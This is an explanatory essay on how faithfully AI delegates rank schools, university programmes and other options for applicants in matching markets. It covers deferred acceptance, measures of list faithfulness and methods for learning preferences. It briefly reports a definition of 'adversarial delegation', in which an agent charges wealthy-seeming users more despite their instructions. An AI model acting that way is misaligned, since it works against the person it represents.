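# How faithfully AI delegates rank options on a person's behalf

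## Ranked lists, the markets that run on them, and the agents that now write them

A matching market assigns people to places or partners by preferences and priorities, not by price alone. Such markets commonly allocate school places, hospital training posts and seats in oversubscribed university courses. Applicants submit rank-order lists, which order their options from most to least preferred, and a fixed procedure turns all the lists into one assignment. People used to write these lists themselves, sometimes with help from a parent, a teacher or a paid adviser. A growing number now leave much of the work to an AI agent, which is software that can take a request in everyday language and carry out the steps by itself. The principal is the person or organisation the list is submitted for, and the delegate is the AI agent that writes or submits it.

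Markets such as public school admissions need ranked lists because prices don't decide who gets a place. A popular school has more applicants than seats, but Che, Grenet and He (2025) point out in their survey *Allocating Students to Schools* that raising tuition until the numbers match would contradict the principle of free public education. The district instead gives each applicant a priority at each school, which may depend on whether a sibling is enrolled there, distance from home or past test scores, and asks families which schools they prefer. Before 2004, New York City did not coordinate admissions centrally. Pupils applied to five of more than 600 programmes, some collected several offers while others waited, and officials placed most of those left over by hand.

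To fill medical residencies, the hospital posts in which new American doctors train, applicants rank hospital programmes and the programmes rank applicants. The American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026) reports 44,344 positions on offer, the most in the match's 74 years. The National Resident Matching Program, which runs the match, counted 53,373 registered applicants, of whom 48,050 certified a rank-order list (NRMP, 2026). Some universities also use students' rankings to fill popular courses, which is complicated because each student needs a timetable that works as a whole.

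### Three students, three schools

Most school systems that assign places centrally use deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Applicants apply to the first school on their list and move to the next if they are rejected. Each school fills its seats with its best applicants so far and rejects the rest, until there are no more rejections. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are applying to three schools with one seat each.

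| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | North | South | West |
| Ben's list | North | West | South |
| Chloe's list | South | North | West |
| North's priority order | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| South's priority order | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| West's priority order | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

In round one, each student applies to the school at the top of their list. Ana and Ben both apply to North, where Ben has priority, so North holds Ben's application and rejects Ana's. Chloe applies to South, which holds her application. In round two, Ana applies to South, the next school on her list. She has priority over Chloe there, so South holds Ana's application and rejects Chloe's. The acceptances are called "deferred" because none is final until the last round. Chloe applies to North in round three and loses to Ben, then applies in round four to West, which has a free seat. The result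 is Ben at North, Ana at South and Chloe at West.

Ana would rather have North, and Chloe would rather have either of the other two schools, but in each case the seat went to someone with a higher priority. Economists call this assignment stable because no student prefers a seat that is empty or that went to someone with a lower priority. Gale and Shapley proved that when students do the applying, every student does at least as well as in any other stable assignment.

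Deferred acceptance is also strategyproof for the students, meaning that no student can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Boston's older procedure, immediate acceptance, was not strategyproof, because it made every acceptance final in the round in which it happened. On the lists above, Ben would take North and Chloe South in the first round, and Ana, rejected at North, would find South full and end up at West. If Ana had misreported her preferences and put South first, her priority there would have won her the seat. Boston parents understood the problem, and one parents' group recommended finding a likeable school with few applicants and putting it at the top. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of the subjects misreported their preferences under immediate acceptance.

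Random serial dictatorship is simpler still. A lottery puts the people in order, and each in turn gets the highest-ranked option on their list that is still available. If the order is Chloe, Ana, Ben, then Chloe gets South, Ana gets North and Ben gets West. Because the procedure ignores the schools' priorities, Ben can lose North even though he has top priority there. The procedure is strategyproof because a person's list doesn't affect when their turn comes or what is left by then. It only determines which of the remaining options they get, so an honest list gets them the one they most prefer.

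Both guarantees depend on people being free to list as many options as they like. If Chloe could name only two schools, her honest list of South and North would leave her without a place under deferred acceptance. She would have to guess which schools were within reach and use one of her two choices on a safe one.

### Why long lists were scarce

So these procedures work best with long lists, but long lists take a lot of effort to rank. Three schools make three pairs to compare, and *n* options make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A methodical person can skip many of them, but the number of comparisons still grows faster than the number of options. A list of 112 options contains 6,216 pairs, and even the most efficient sorting method needs about 600 comparisons in the worst case. At a minute each, those comparisons take ten hours, not counting the time spent learning about the options. People who face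 a task like this tend to leave the list half-sorted.

After the gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, students submit an ordered list of colleges and programmes. *From Scores to Careers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some provinces now allow up to 112 choices, up from six to ten before. A government system works through the students from the highest score down and gives each the highest option on their list that still has room. This is a serial dictatorship ordered by exam score instead of by lottery. A student whose options are all full by then can end up with no college. A longer list reduces that risk but takes more work to fill, and students have about a week to submit it.

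Commercial platforms mostly avoid asking people for full rankings. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents make more market designs practical by making it easier to find out what people want. (The title refers to Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of firms by the costs of using markets.) Their main example is deferred acceptance. They say many labour markets and matching services could benefit from it, but it needs comprehensive rankings, which are taxing to write and expensive to collect. Platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers, and the dating app Tinder therefore rely on recommendations. According to the chapter, these steer everyone towards the same "best" options and leave many people unmatched. An agent that can rank thousands of options from a paragraph about someone's tastes would remove the obstacle to collecting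 full rankings.

It is debatable how much of the platforms' behaviour this explains. Freelancers and clients arrive at all hours and bargain over pay, so a procedure that collects everyone's list by a deadline would suit them badly even if the lists took no effort to write. The residency match used ranked lists decades before anyone could delegate them to a machine. The argument seems strongest for markets that already use lists, where the lists have grown longer than people can comfortably fill. In those markets, an applicant can now get a complete ranking from a short conversation with an AI delegate.

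### Delegates in use: the Chinese university season

That has already happened on a large scale. In June 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were rolling out application agents for the 12.9 million students who had taken that year's gaokao, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). The Education Ministry also offers AI recommendations. Zhang (2026), in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, cites a market research firm's figure that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or to generate an application plan. That figure includes both candidates who looked up one college and those who took a whole list from AI.

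Much of the new services' appeal is that they are free. Human advice usually costs more than 5,000 yuan (about $740), and fewer than 5% of families pay for it, according to Alibaba's product head in *Alibaba presenta asesor gratuito de IA para admisión a la universidad* (2026). *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant. The driver said the family had previously known only the universities near home, and that chatbots now showed them where in the country the son's score could get him in. Any criticism of the tools has to take into account that this family would otherwise have had a much narrower list.

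It is harder to tell whether the lists suit the students. Chen and colleagues interviewed 32 students, relatives and advisers about Quark GaoKao, an earlier Alibaba tool. A user entered a province and a score, set filters such as region, and received a list of colleges with an estimated chance of admission to each. After the user trimmed the list, the app exported a pre-filled form for the government system. In one example, a score of 600 in Henan province produced 16 colleges that were hard to get into, 46 with good chances and 447 safe ones. The user could sort these by chance of admission or by planned number of admissions, but neither order reflected what the student liked. The app also had a view that started from preferred subjects, but all the participants said they used the default, which started from colleges.

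Eight of the 32 complained that AI tools left out personal preferences and interests. One parent said a tool suggested unpopular programmes the family did not want, only because the score just met the cutoff. In another family, the recommendations drew on the child's personality test and still got the child's interests wrong. Parents were the main users, often with little involvement from the student. This makes it unclear who the principal is, since a list can follow a parent's instructions exactly and still not reflect the student's preferences. The interviewers found participants by word of mouth and through social media, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. Nearly all the families had applied in 2023 or 2024, before the current agents were available.

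Alibaba's 2026 agent, Qwen, takes in more information. Caijing's *千问高考志愿填报Agent上线，打破志愿填报信息差* (2026) describes how it picks up remarks such as enjoying contact with people or not wanting to live too far from home, and uses them to write a report of 15 to 40 pages that draws on data about almost 3,000 universities. (Alibaba issued nearly 13 million such reports the year before.) A student who objects to a college or asks for a few more finance programmes gets a revised version at once. If the recommended programmes point in too many directions, the agent advises the student to narrow them without being asked. These are the company's own descriptions of its product, and a list that changes on request may still not match what the student wants, particularly if the student doesn't think to object to an entry as far down as line 70.

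### What a complete list can hide

Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may fail to recover its principal's preferences. The first, which they call articulation limits, is that the principal cannot say everything. For example, ranking the entire Netflix catalogue for an assistant is impractical, even for someone who could in principle work out the order. The second, synthesis limits, is that the agent may misread what the principal did say, by drawing a bad inference or making something up. They expect these problems to grow with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and much else, and small errors in reporting these preferences can spread.

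Ana could lose her place at South through either failure. Suppose she tells a delegate that she wants good science teaching and a short journey. North is best on both counts, South has better laboratories than West, and West is closer to home. Ana has not said which matters more, so the delegate has to guess how to order South and West. It submits North, West, South. Under deferred acceptance, North rejects her, West admits her and Chloe gets the place at South. If Ana had said that laboratories came first and the delegate had overlooked it, the list and the result would be the same. The school district sees only three schools in a valid order, so it cannot tell either case from a list that Ana wrote herself.

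Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract: just as no contract covers every contingency, no set of instructions covers every choice among many options. They consider some gap between what people prefer and what their agents choose inevitable, and treat whether an agent fills that gap itself or defers to the person as a design choice.

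When applicants wrote their own lists and ran out of patience, they stopped early, and anyone could see where. An AI delegate fills in the whole list. Some of the order will come from the applicant, but the rest may come from admission statistics, the model's own leanings or a guess, and readers can't tell from the list which parts reflect the applicant's preferences.

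## What a faithful list is and how to measure it

A faithful list matches the principal's actual preferences. A truthful report gives the order the delegate believes the principal prefers, even if that belief is wrong. When Ana's delegate overlooked how much she cared about laboratories and submitted North, West, South, its report was truthful but the list was unfaithful. An untruthful report can also produce a faithful list. If a delegate wrongly believes West is Ana's second choice but moves South above it because it expects West to be full, it submits her real order by accident.

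Experiments on matching markets often measure only truthfulness. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that agents built on language models reported preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable deferred acceptance markets. This is reassuring about the last step, submitting the list. But researchers can only count truthful reports if they know the agent's preferences in advance, whereas a real delegate has to learn the person's preferences. If it learns them incorrectly, it could truthfully report what it learned every time and still submit the wrong list for everyone it serves.

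### Four routes to the same wrong list

Ana's delegate could rank the options North, West, South because of random error. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so a delegate given the same notes about Ana may rank South above West on one run and below it on the next. Running the delegate several times reveals this error, and taking the most common order removes much of it.

Repetition does not reduce systematic bias, which skews results in the same direction every time. A delegate might overrate short journeys for all its applicants. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had a model answer survey questions as particular people would. When the model had only a person's demographic details, its answers matched that person's 61% of the time. Those same answers matched the ones it gave with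 no information about the person 75% of the time.

A bias can also depend on who the principal is. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as an agent recommending higher prices to users it infers to be wealthy, even if they ask it not to. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it covers both an unnoticed bias and a deliberate choice.

If nothing Ana has said or done settles the order of South and West, the pair is undetermined, so neither order is correct and the delegate invents a preference by submitting one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on 60 comparisons between bundles (sets of items valued together) that the stated preferences did not settle. The models almost never recognised that these comparisons were undetermined, though they answered all 60 matching comparisons correctly when the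 preferences did settle the answer. A high score on answerable questions therefore doesn't show that a model will notice unanswerable ones.

Finally, a delegate may have the right order and deliberately submit a different one. This can be in the principal's interest. Under immediate acceptance, for example, Ana would have got a seat at South if it had been listed first. People also misreport their preferences under immediate acceptance, but they do so much less under deferred acceptance. In an experiment that Che and colleagues describe, 72% of participants reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance. Anyone who tests a delegate against lists people submitted in the past therefore needs to know which procedure those people faced.

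### What to compare the list with

Scoring a list requires some record of what the principal prefers. The principal's own full ranking would cover every pair, but people rarely finish sorting a long list. When Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to rank 50 tasks in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, participants tended to arrange their favourites and left most of the rest where they were. Suppose someone sorts a top 15 carefully and leaves the other 35 in random order. Those 35 options form 595 of the list's 1,225 pairs. A delegate that knew the person's tastes perfectly would disagree with about half of those 595, and so would appear to get almost a quarter of all pairs wrong.

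Choosing from a handful of options is much easier, and Rusak and colleagues used choices among at most three tasks as a check. The answer probably reflects a real preference. But a choice from three options settles only two pairs (the winner against each of the others) and gives no direct information about the other 1,223 pairs. The score also depends on which options the tester picks, since a delegate will do better when the options are far apart than when they are nearly tied.

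Another approach is to test whether the delegate can predict later choices that it hasn't been shown. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and gave those choices to an AI agent. The same people then chose from 13 new pairs. The experimenters didn't tell them that these choices would be compared with the agent's predictions, in case they tried to be consistent instead of choosing what they wanted. The agent predicted 74% of the new choices. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65%, so the earlier choices added only nine percentage points. Accuracy also depended on the mix of questions, as the informed agent predicted 99% of choices on easy pairs and 69% on hard ones.

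Testing a list against later choices has a drawback, because people change their minds for good reasons. In *Match or Mismatch*, Narita (2015) used New York data to show that families' choices of school changed after the initial match as they learned more about the schools. A list that was faithful when submitted could therefore fail a test against choices made a month later. Ellis and Huang also point out that what people choose may differ from what they say they want, for instance because they give too much weight to the present. It is then unclear whether a delegate should follow what people choose or what they say they want.

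Approval after reflection partly solves this problem, because it lets people overrule choices they regard as mistakes. But people approve too easily. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written answers and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. People would surely be more alert to a change in their first-choice school, but they might well miss a switch between lines 60 and 61. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices, so a principal who approves a wrong list may come to prefer it.

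People may be less critical of a delegate they helped build. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well. When Fell put new scenarios to the people and their agents, the answers matched only some of the time, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to measure faithfulness by approval alone.

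### How well people agree with themselves

Whatever the standard, people are not fully consistent. If Ana prefers South to West on Monday but West to South on Thursday, no single list can match both answers. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions again, often after two weeks.

*A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys* (Mørkbak and Olsen, 2014) reports the test closest to ranking real options. In it, 25 people in Copenhagen made 12 choices, each between three kinds of apples at different prices. One choice, drawn at random, was binding, so participants paid for those apples and took them home. Two weeks later, they made the same choice 78.7% of the time, compared with 45% expected by chance. They were more likely to switch when they valued the options about equally. In other studies the paper reviews,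 agreement ranged from 75–87% over four months in one to little more than half after a year in another.

Two larger studies compared how consistently people answered with how well an AI model predicted their answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025) tested 2,058 Americans on behavioural experiments and purchase decisions. Park and colleagues tested 1,052 on questions from a long-running social survey.

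| | Baseline without personal information | AI prediction | Person's own retest | AI as share of retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 59.2% (random guessing) | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88% | 56% |
| Park and colleagues | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |

Dividing the AI's score by the retest score makes the AI look almost as good as the person, partly because random guessing alone would reach 72% of the retest score in the first study. The last column is a better measure of what the AI learned about individuals, because it shows how far the AI got from the baseline towards the person's own consistency.

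A person's inconsistency limits how high any delegate can score, but the limit is somewhat higher than the person's own retest score. Suppose Ana would pick South over West nine times out of ten, independently each time. Two of her answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a delegate that always put South first would match her answer 90% of the time. The same applies to correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that, in classical test theory, the correlation between a measured score and the true score is the square root of the measure's reliability. Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on survey questions with ordered answers, which would put the limit at about 0.87.

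### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

The usual way to compare two complete rankings is the Kendall distance, *K*, which is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. It runs from 0 for identical lists to the total number of pairs, 1,225 for 50 options, when one list reverses the other. Dividing by that total gives the share of pairs in the wrong order:

*d* = *K* ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Many papers report Kendall's correlation coefficient, τ, instead. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) gives its relation to *d* as τ = 1 − 2*d*. A delegate that gets 245 of the 1,225 pairs wrong therefore has a *d* of 0.2, a pairwise agreement of 80% and a τ of 0.6. A random list gets about half the pairs wrong, so its τ is near zero.

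The plain distance treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom, where few people ever end up. Some versions give each position its own weight, but *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) notes that there is no obvious way to set all those weights. Rusak and colleagues took theirs from the market. They simulated 1,000 random serial dictatorships with 50 participants each and recorded how far down their lists people's assigned tasks were. More than 90% of the matches came from the top 15 ranks. If *w*(*r*) is the chance of being matched with one's *r*th choice, and *i* and *j* are the positions of two options on the principal's list, the weighted distance is:

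*d*<sub>w</sub> = [sum of *w*(*i*) + *w*(*j*) over the pairs in opposite order] ÷ [sum of *w*(*i*) + *w*(*j*) over all pairs]

Rusak and colleagues used this measure to find participants with similar tastes, but it can also compare a delegate's list with its principal's. They added a small amount to every weight because otherwise two lists that differed only in ranks where nobody was matched would have a distance of zero.

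### Distance is not harm

Ana's true order is North, South, West. If her delegate swaps North and South, she applies to South first under deferred acceptance and keeps her seat there, the same seat she would have got with her true list. If the delegate swaps South and West instead, she ends up at West, her last choice. Both lists have a Kendall distance of one from her true order.

Weighting can make the comparison worse. If applicants in general had a 60% chance of their first choice, 30% of their second and 10% of their third, the weighted distance would be 0.45 for the harmless swap and 0.2 for the one that loses Ana her place. Even weights that match her own chances exactly, with 100% on her second choice, give both swaps a distance of 0.5.

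The harm depends on Ana's menu, the schools she could still get given what everyone else reported. Ben's priority rules out North, so her menu is South and West, and deferred acceptance gives her whichever is higher on her list. An applicant who lists 50 options and has five on the menu gets the best of those five as long as it is listed above the other four. Only four of the 1,225 pairwise comparisons matter, but the applicant can't know in advance which four.

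The loss to the principal can be written as:

loss = *u*(best option on the menu) − *u*(option assigned)

Here *u* is cardinal utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers each option. Since the menu is uncertain when the list is submitted, the useful figure is the average loss over the menus the person might face. Say Ana values North at 1, South at 0.9 and West at 0.2, and South and West are always open to her. If the list swaps South and West, she loses 0.7 when she can't get into North and nothing otherwise. If it swaps North and South, she loses 0.1 when she can get into North and nothing otherwise. The South–West swap is therefore worse on average unless her chance of getting into North is at least 7/8.

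Students can misplace a school on their list, or leave it out, without changing where they are admitted if they are right that it won't admit them. Real admissions data are consistent with this. In *Beyond Truth-Telling*, Fack, Grenet and He (2015) analysed school choices in Paris and rejected the hypothesis that students listed schools in their true order of preference. They could not reject the hypothesis that the outcome was stable, with each student at their favourite among the schools they qualified for.

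Pairwise agreement is the better measure for comparing models because it does not depend on what other applicants submit, and testers can estimate it from a sample of pairs. One person's final assignment is weak evidence about a model, because a careless delegate can get lucky, as the one that swapped North and South did. However, pairwise agreement ignores how strongly people feel. Wu trained models to predict preferences from data in which some answers had been flipped. With 10% flipped, prediction accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In the smaller model, flipping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

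The loss in the final assignment matters most to the principal, because a delegate that orders 95% of pairs correctly can still make the principal miss a good place if its few errors involve options the principal could have had. This loss is harder to estimate, since it requires simulated markets and some idea of how much better one option is than another.

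## Learning what the principal wants: instructions, past choices and questions

A delegate needs evidence of what its principal prefers before it can rank anything. Ana can write instructions, or the delegate can look at her past choices or ask her questions. Instructions take only a minute or two to write, but people leave things out, as Ana did when she asked for good science teaching and a short journey without saying which mattered more. Past choices take no extra effort from her if a record exists, but they don't show why she made them. The delegate can use questions to find out whatever is missing, but each one takes up her time, and it may ask about things that make no difference to the list.

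### Instructions against past choices

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang compared instructions with past choices directly. After making their first 13 choices between lotteries, the 267 subjects wrote a prompt telling an AI agent, in their own words, how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to take care. One agent received only the prompt and another only the 13 choices. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. The agent with the prompt predicted 71% of the subjects' new choices, and the agent with the past choices predicted 74%.

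The difference of three percentage points is a third of the nine points that the choices added to what an agent could predict without knowing the person. The prompt added six. Two of the 13 choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they came from the difficult pairs or from pairs that tested for inconsistent attitudes to risk. With two choices from easy pairs, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, the agent reached only 68%.

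The prompts did worse mainly because of what people wrote in them. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject, using the subject's 13 choices and the same instructions the subject had received. An agent working from these prompts predicted 73% of the new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from using the choices directly. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often, while people preferred words like "highest" and "chance". A prompt can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, but most people don't write one that does so without help. Claude needed the choices to write its prompts, so this method doesn't help someone who has no record of past choices.

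Past choices were the better input for 46% of subjects and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. Choices had the largest advantage among people who departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under the theory, that change shouldn't affect the preference. The two agents did about equally well for subjects who showed no reversals of this kind. Each reversal, out of a possible four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people who show these reversals have more parts and are harder to put into words. If so, preferences about schools or degrees may be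 even harder to describe, though the experiment didn't test that.

Subjects also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they misjudged which agent was better or greatly overestimated the difference. A service that lets users decide how to brief their delegate therefore can't count on them to choose the better way.

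The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts, so its weakness was in writing prompts, not following them. When a person's written prompt and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%, so two delegates given the same instructions and history could make different decisions for the same person.

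It is unclear how much of this carries over to long rankings. Subjects saw two lotteries at a time, with summary figures for each, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. A list of 112 degree programmes involves many more considerations, and a school-leaver has no past degree choices for a delegate to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that people leave useful information out of their instructions, but much weaker evidence that a delegate could rank 112 programmes better from past choices.

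### When everyone wants the same thing

People with the same preferences can give different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had each participant write a "strategic playbook" for AI agents bargaining over a used Toyota Camry, with one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller. If the agents failed to agree on a price, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share of that $4,000 gap, so they all had the same goal. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts.

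The outcomes still depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. In a matching market, two applicants with identical preferences could end up with different lists because one writes better prompts.

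In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with one another without checking back. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Perhaps the interviews made the agents' instructions more alike, whereas participants in the car experiment had to think of everything themselves. This is only a guess, because the two markets differed in many other ways.

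An interview can miss things too. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned. The agent had judged the person's taste very well but did not know about the first snowboard.

### Why a choice needs explaining

Suppose Ana once chose a science course ten minutes from home over a drama course across town. Her delegate can't tell whether she chose it for the subject or the shorter journey, which it needs to know to rank South and West. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a general problem with learning from choices, because options usually differ in many ways at once. Its example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order didn't, but a standard statistical model treats both differences as equally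 plausible reasons.

In a method developed by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model generates reasons someone might have for choosing each option and condenses them into a short list of considerations, such as emotional depth for films. The system then uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each consideration and displays the estimates in plain words so that the person can correct them. The researchers tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Restricting the model to the listed considerations improved its predictions of unseen choices, and people's corrections could improve them further.

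When an agent has few past choices to learn from, a written description of the person's preferences may be the better starting point. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* compares written profiles with collaborative filtering, which predicts what people will like from the histories of others with similar tastes. The profiles were much better when there was little history and remained competitive as it grew, but combining profiles with histories worked best. In the lottery experiment, two choices helped as much as a whole prompt, but they were between lotteries very like the ones the agent had to predict. Knowing two films someone enjoyed helps much less in predicting what they will think of a third.

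### Choosing the next question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) made an early case for letting the model ask the questions. People spent five minutes writing a prompt, labelling examples or answering a model's questions, and the model then predicted their judgements on new cases. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than prompts or examples for recommending articles and checking email addresses. For judgements on whether it is ever acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, questions did about as well as prompts. People found answering questions less effort, and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. The 2023 version made a weaker claim, describing the method as "(sometimes)" more accurate.

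Li and colleagues had also tried letting people talk freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task. A more disciplined approach is to work out in advance how much each possible question would reveal. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have the model list possible descriptions of what the person wants and estimate how the person would answer each candidate question if each description were true. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

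expected information gain = *H*(answer) − average *H*(answer, if the delegate knew what the person wanted)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely and zero if the delegate already knows what the person will say. The subtraction removes uncertainty unrelated to what the delegate is trying to learn.

Suppose the delegate knows that North is Ana's first choice, and thinks one of four things matters most to her: laboratories, small classes, a short journey or sports grounds. All four are equally likely. South is better than West for laboratories and small classes, and West is better for the journey and sports grounds. The delegate considers five questions.

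| Question | Chance of "yes" | Bits learned about what matters most | Bits learned about South versus West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a friendly school? | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Do you like blue more than green? | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Do laboratories matter most? | 25% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Do facilities (laboratories or sports grounds) matter most? | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Do lessons (laboratories or small classes) matter most? | 50% | 1 | 1 |

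Asking Ana which colour she likes has zero gain, because each answer is equally likely whatever matters most to her. A method that looked only for unpredictable answers would still rate that question as highly as the one about lessons, since the delegate has no idea which colour she likes. The question about facilities rules out half the possibilities but doesn't help with the list. If Ana says yes, she may care most about laboratories, which would favour South, or sports grounds, which would favour West, so the order is as uncertain as before. Her answer about lessons settles the order, even though the delegate still doesn't know whether she cares more about laboratories or class size.

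Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on the game 20 Questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, guessed the right animal 45% of the time when told only to ask informative questions, 70% when it used its own judgement to choose among the method's candidate questions, and 93% when it chose among them by calculating the expected gain. Without a step that discarded guesses inconsistent with earlier answers, success fell to 25%, so keeping track of the answers mattered even more than how the questions were chosen. Newer models may need less help with this, but a delegate that forgets its principal's earlier answers will waste even well-chosen questions.

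The method also improved film recommendations in a test that asked each of 200 simulated viewers five multiple-choice questions. As the colour question would suggest, choosing the question with the least predictable answer worked no better than letting the model choose its questions freely.

### How few questions are enough

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) choose questions by a criterion similar to the table's last column. Their system asks the question that should reveal most about the answers it must later predict, and stops when the best remaining question is worth only a small fraction of what the first was. They tested it on the recorded answers of 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and trust. The system stopped after an average of about eight of the 131 available questions, which gave 94% of the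 improvement in accuracy from knowing all of a respondent's answers.

However, that improvement was small. An older method of adaptive testing achieved at most 42% of it and was only 1.65 percentage points less accurate, which implies that the full questionnaire added little more than three points. The figure of eight questions also doesn't transfer to other subjects. On a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, the system achieved 62.5% of the improvement with a quarter of the available questions. Xu and colleagues also caution that survey answers are only modest predictors of behavior, and a delegate usually has to predict a decision.

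Many tests of questioning use simulated people, who are more patient than real ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask about general tastes before specific ones, such as a film's genre before its director. They took complete written profiles of film viewers, removed details one at a time, and taught the model to ask the question that would recover each one. A second model played the viewer, answering from the profile or replying that it didn't know if the profile had no answer. A real person might make up an answer instead, and the delegate would record it as a preference.

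Real people also give short answers. In a test reported in *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people answered questions from an AI system trying to find an object they had in mind. About 89% of their answers to open-ended questions were three words or fewer, while simulated users wrote at length. All 20 people preferred yes-or-no questions, which took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer, compared with 9.3 seconds for open-ended ones.

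Delegates should ask an open-ended question before any yes-or-no questions. It takes a few seconds longer, but it can add a possibility that the delegate had missed. In the example above, the calculation considered only the four things the delegate had thought of. If Ana most wants to be at the same school as her sister, none of the five questions would bring that up.

### Matching the input to the list

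With three schools, the delegate can ask Ana about all three pairs and doesn't need to know her general preferences. With 112 programmes, it has to learn from instructions or questions how the applicant weighs factors that apply across the whole list, such as subject, distance and cost. It can then ask for direct comparisons only when two programmes are nearly tied. The most useful comparisons are between programmes the applicant has a realistic chance of getting into.

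Past choices are most useful where people often make similar decisions, as when they pick shifts or order groceries. Someone applying to university has no such history, but the delegate can create one by offering a few pairs of realistic programmes and asking which the applicant would take. The lottery experiment suggests using difficult pairs, since two easy choices added little. Asking for the reason behind each choice also helps, because the choice alone doesn't show which difference decided it.

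For a low-stakes list, it may not be worth writing more than a couple of sentences of instructions. *When to Ask a Question (2026)* models this trade-off by giving users a net benefit that rises with how well the result fits their preferences and falls with each question they answer. Choosing a university justifies many more questions. At the speed people answered in the object-finding test, thirty open-ended questions would take under five minutes. Even if questions about degrees took ten times as long, answering them would take less than an hour, for a decision that affects years of someone's life.

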